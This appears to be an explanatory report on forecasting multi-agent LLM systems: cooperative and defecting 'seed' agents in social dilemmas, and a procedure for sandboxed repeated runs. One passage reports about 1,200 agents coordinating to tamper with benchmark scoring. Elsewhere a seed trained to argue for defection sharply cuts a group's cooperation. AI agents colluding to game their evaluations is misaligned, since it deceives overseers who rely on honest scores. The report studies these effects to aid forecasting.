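In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to move a group into a cooperative basin by adding agents that argue for cooperation. Their main game is a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five, whose members discuss each move and then vote. They trained a copy of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on cooperative arguments written by a larger model. Adding one such "seed" to four ordinary Qwen agents raised the team's cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%.

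The seed worked mainly by persuasion. When it could announce its vote but not give reasons, the cooperation rate was 38%. This may help explain why the single cooperative Claude agent couldn't save the orchard in Guo and colleagues' game, where agents couldn't talk to each other.

Replacing the seeds with ordinary agents directly tested whether a team's history affects its behavior. Teams with three seeds cooperated all the time, and they still cooperated 82.5% of the time after the replacement, far more than teams that had never had a seed. Both groups then had the same kind of agents and the same rules, so the difference came from their history. But the researchers replaced the seeds only after cooperation had become stable, and each game lasted just ten rounds, so the effect could fade in a longer game.

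Seeding a population with cooperative agents takes more seeds when agents meet in pairs. In a simulated trading world with 100 agents, making 20% of them cooperative seeds didn't help the ordinary agents trade with each other. Late in the simulation, 9.7% of trades between ordinary agents succeeded, compared with 17.9% without seeds. With 50% seeds, 55.3% succeeded. Seeding can also spread defection. One seed trained to argue for defecting cut cooperation among Llama 3.1 8B agents from 62% to 13%.

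### A procedure for forecasters

A real deployment gives only one history. Passaro and colleagues recount that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and coordinated to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark. That record alone can't show how often the same agents would do it again. To estimate that, a forecaster has to run copies of the system, in a sandbox if the agents could cause harm.

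Before running anything, the forecaster should list each agent's model version, prompt, memory and tools, who can communicate with whom, and who can change any of this. They should also list the possible outcomes, including the equilibria, lasting disagreement, cycles and any behaviour a model tends towards regardless of payoff. If each agent has only a few choices and a short memory, the forecaster can extract each agent's policy as a table and use the tables to simulate many more runs. Otherwise, the forecaster has to run the actual agents.

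The forecaster next varies the starting history, giving some groups empty memories and starting others already settled on each possible outcome. The starting history matters little if every group moves to the same outcome, but a great deal if groups stay where they began, at least for the length of the test. The forecaster then changes the model, prompt wording, memory length, network and number of agents, one at a time. Prompt wording is included because small changes to the instructions affected the prices set by GPT-4 agents in the pricing study. Adding committed agents, especially at hubs, tests how easily someone could overturn the outcome.

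Each setting needs many runs from the same starting state. The thirty runs suggested for deep learners are a better minimum than the eight used in the song experiment. Including a group whose members can't see each other's choices helps separate the model's own preferences from the effects of interaction.

Some features may recur across runs even when others vary. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports repeated runs of a world of 50 agents from the same start, in which some of the same pairs formed relationships more often than chance would explain. A forecaster could predict those pairs with some confidence without being able to predict the whole network.

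After deployment, the forecaster should watch agents' early choices, the agents with many connections, and the notes agents write. One study copied each agent's complete state at set times and tested the copies separately to avoid disturbing the running system. The forecaster should make a new forecast when a model changes, because the change can simultaneously alter every agent that uses it.

Predicting a single outcome is reasonable when nearly all runs end the same way, from different starting points and under small changes to the settings. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) gives an example with 20 Claude Opus 4.8 agents choosing among 16 positions. When an operator gave agents a bonus of 18 for choosing position 0 and a competing reward peaked at 8.4 at position 12, all 20 agents settled on position 0 in all eight runs.

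When the bonus was only 6, seven runs ended at or near position 12 and one near position 0, so a forecast for this setting should give a probability for each outcome. One run in eight is weak evidence, since the 95% interval for the probability of ending near position 0 is about 0.3% to 53%. Raising the bonus to 6.5 didn't move the group to position 0, but cutting the peak of the competing reward to 2.4 did so in every run. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a small improvement in incentives will produce a small improvement in behaviour. The experiment used one model in a very simple world and, together with a separate set of tests, cost about $139.

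A forecaster also needs a distribution when the outcome depends on events that haven't happened yet. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated a market for AI systems 50 times with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one company's final market share ranged from 7% to 81%. Its share ranged from 7% to 44% in runs where it had a critical incident in round 7, and from 32% to 73% in runs where its first critical incident came in round 20 or later. The 50 runs contained only ten different histories of incidents, so these ranges don't give reliable probabilities. With more histories, a forecaster could give a separate distribution for each case and switch to the relevant one when an incident occurs.
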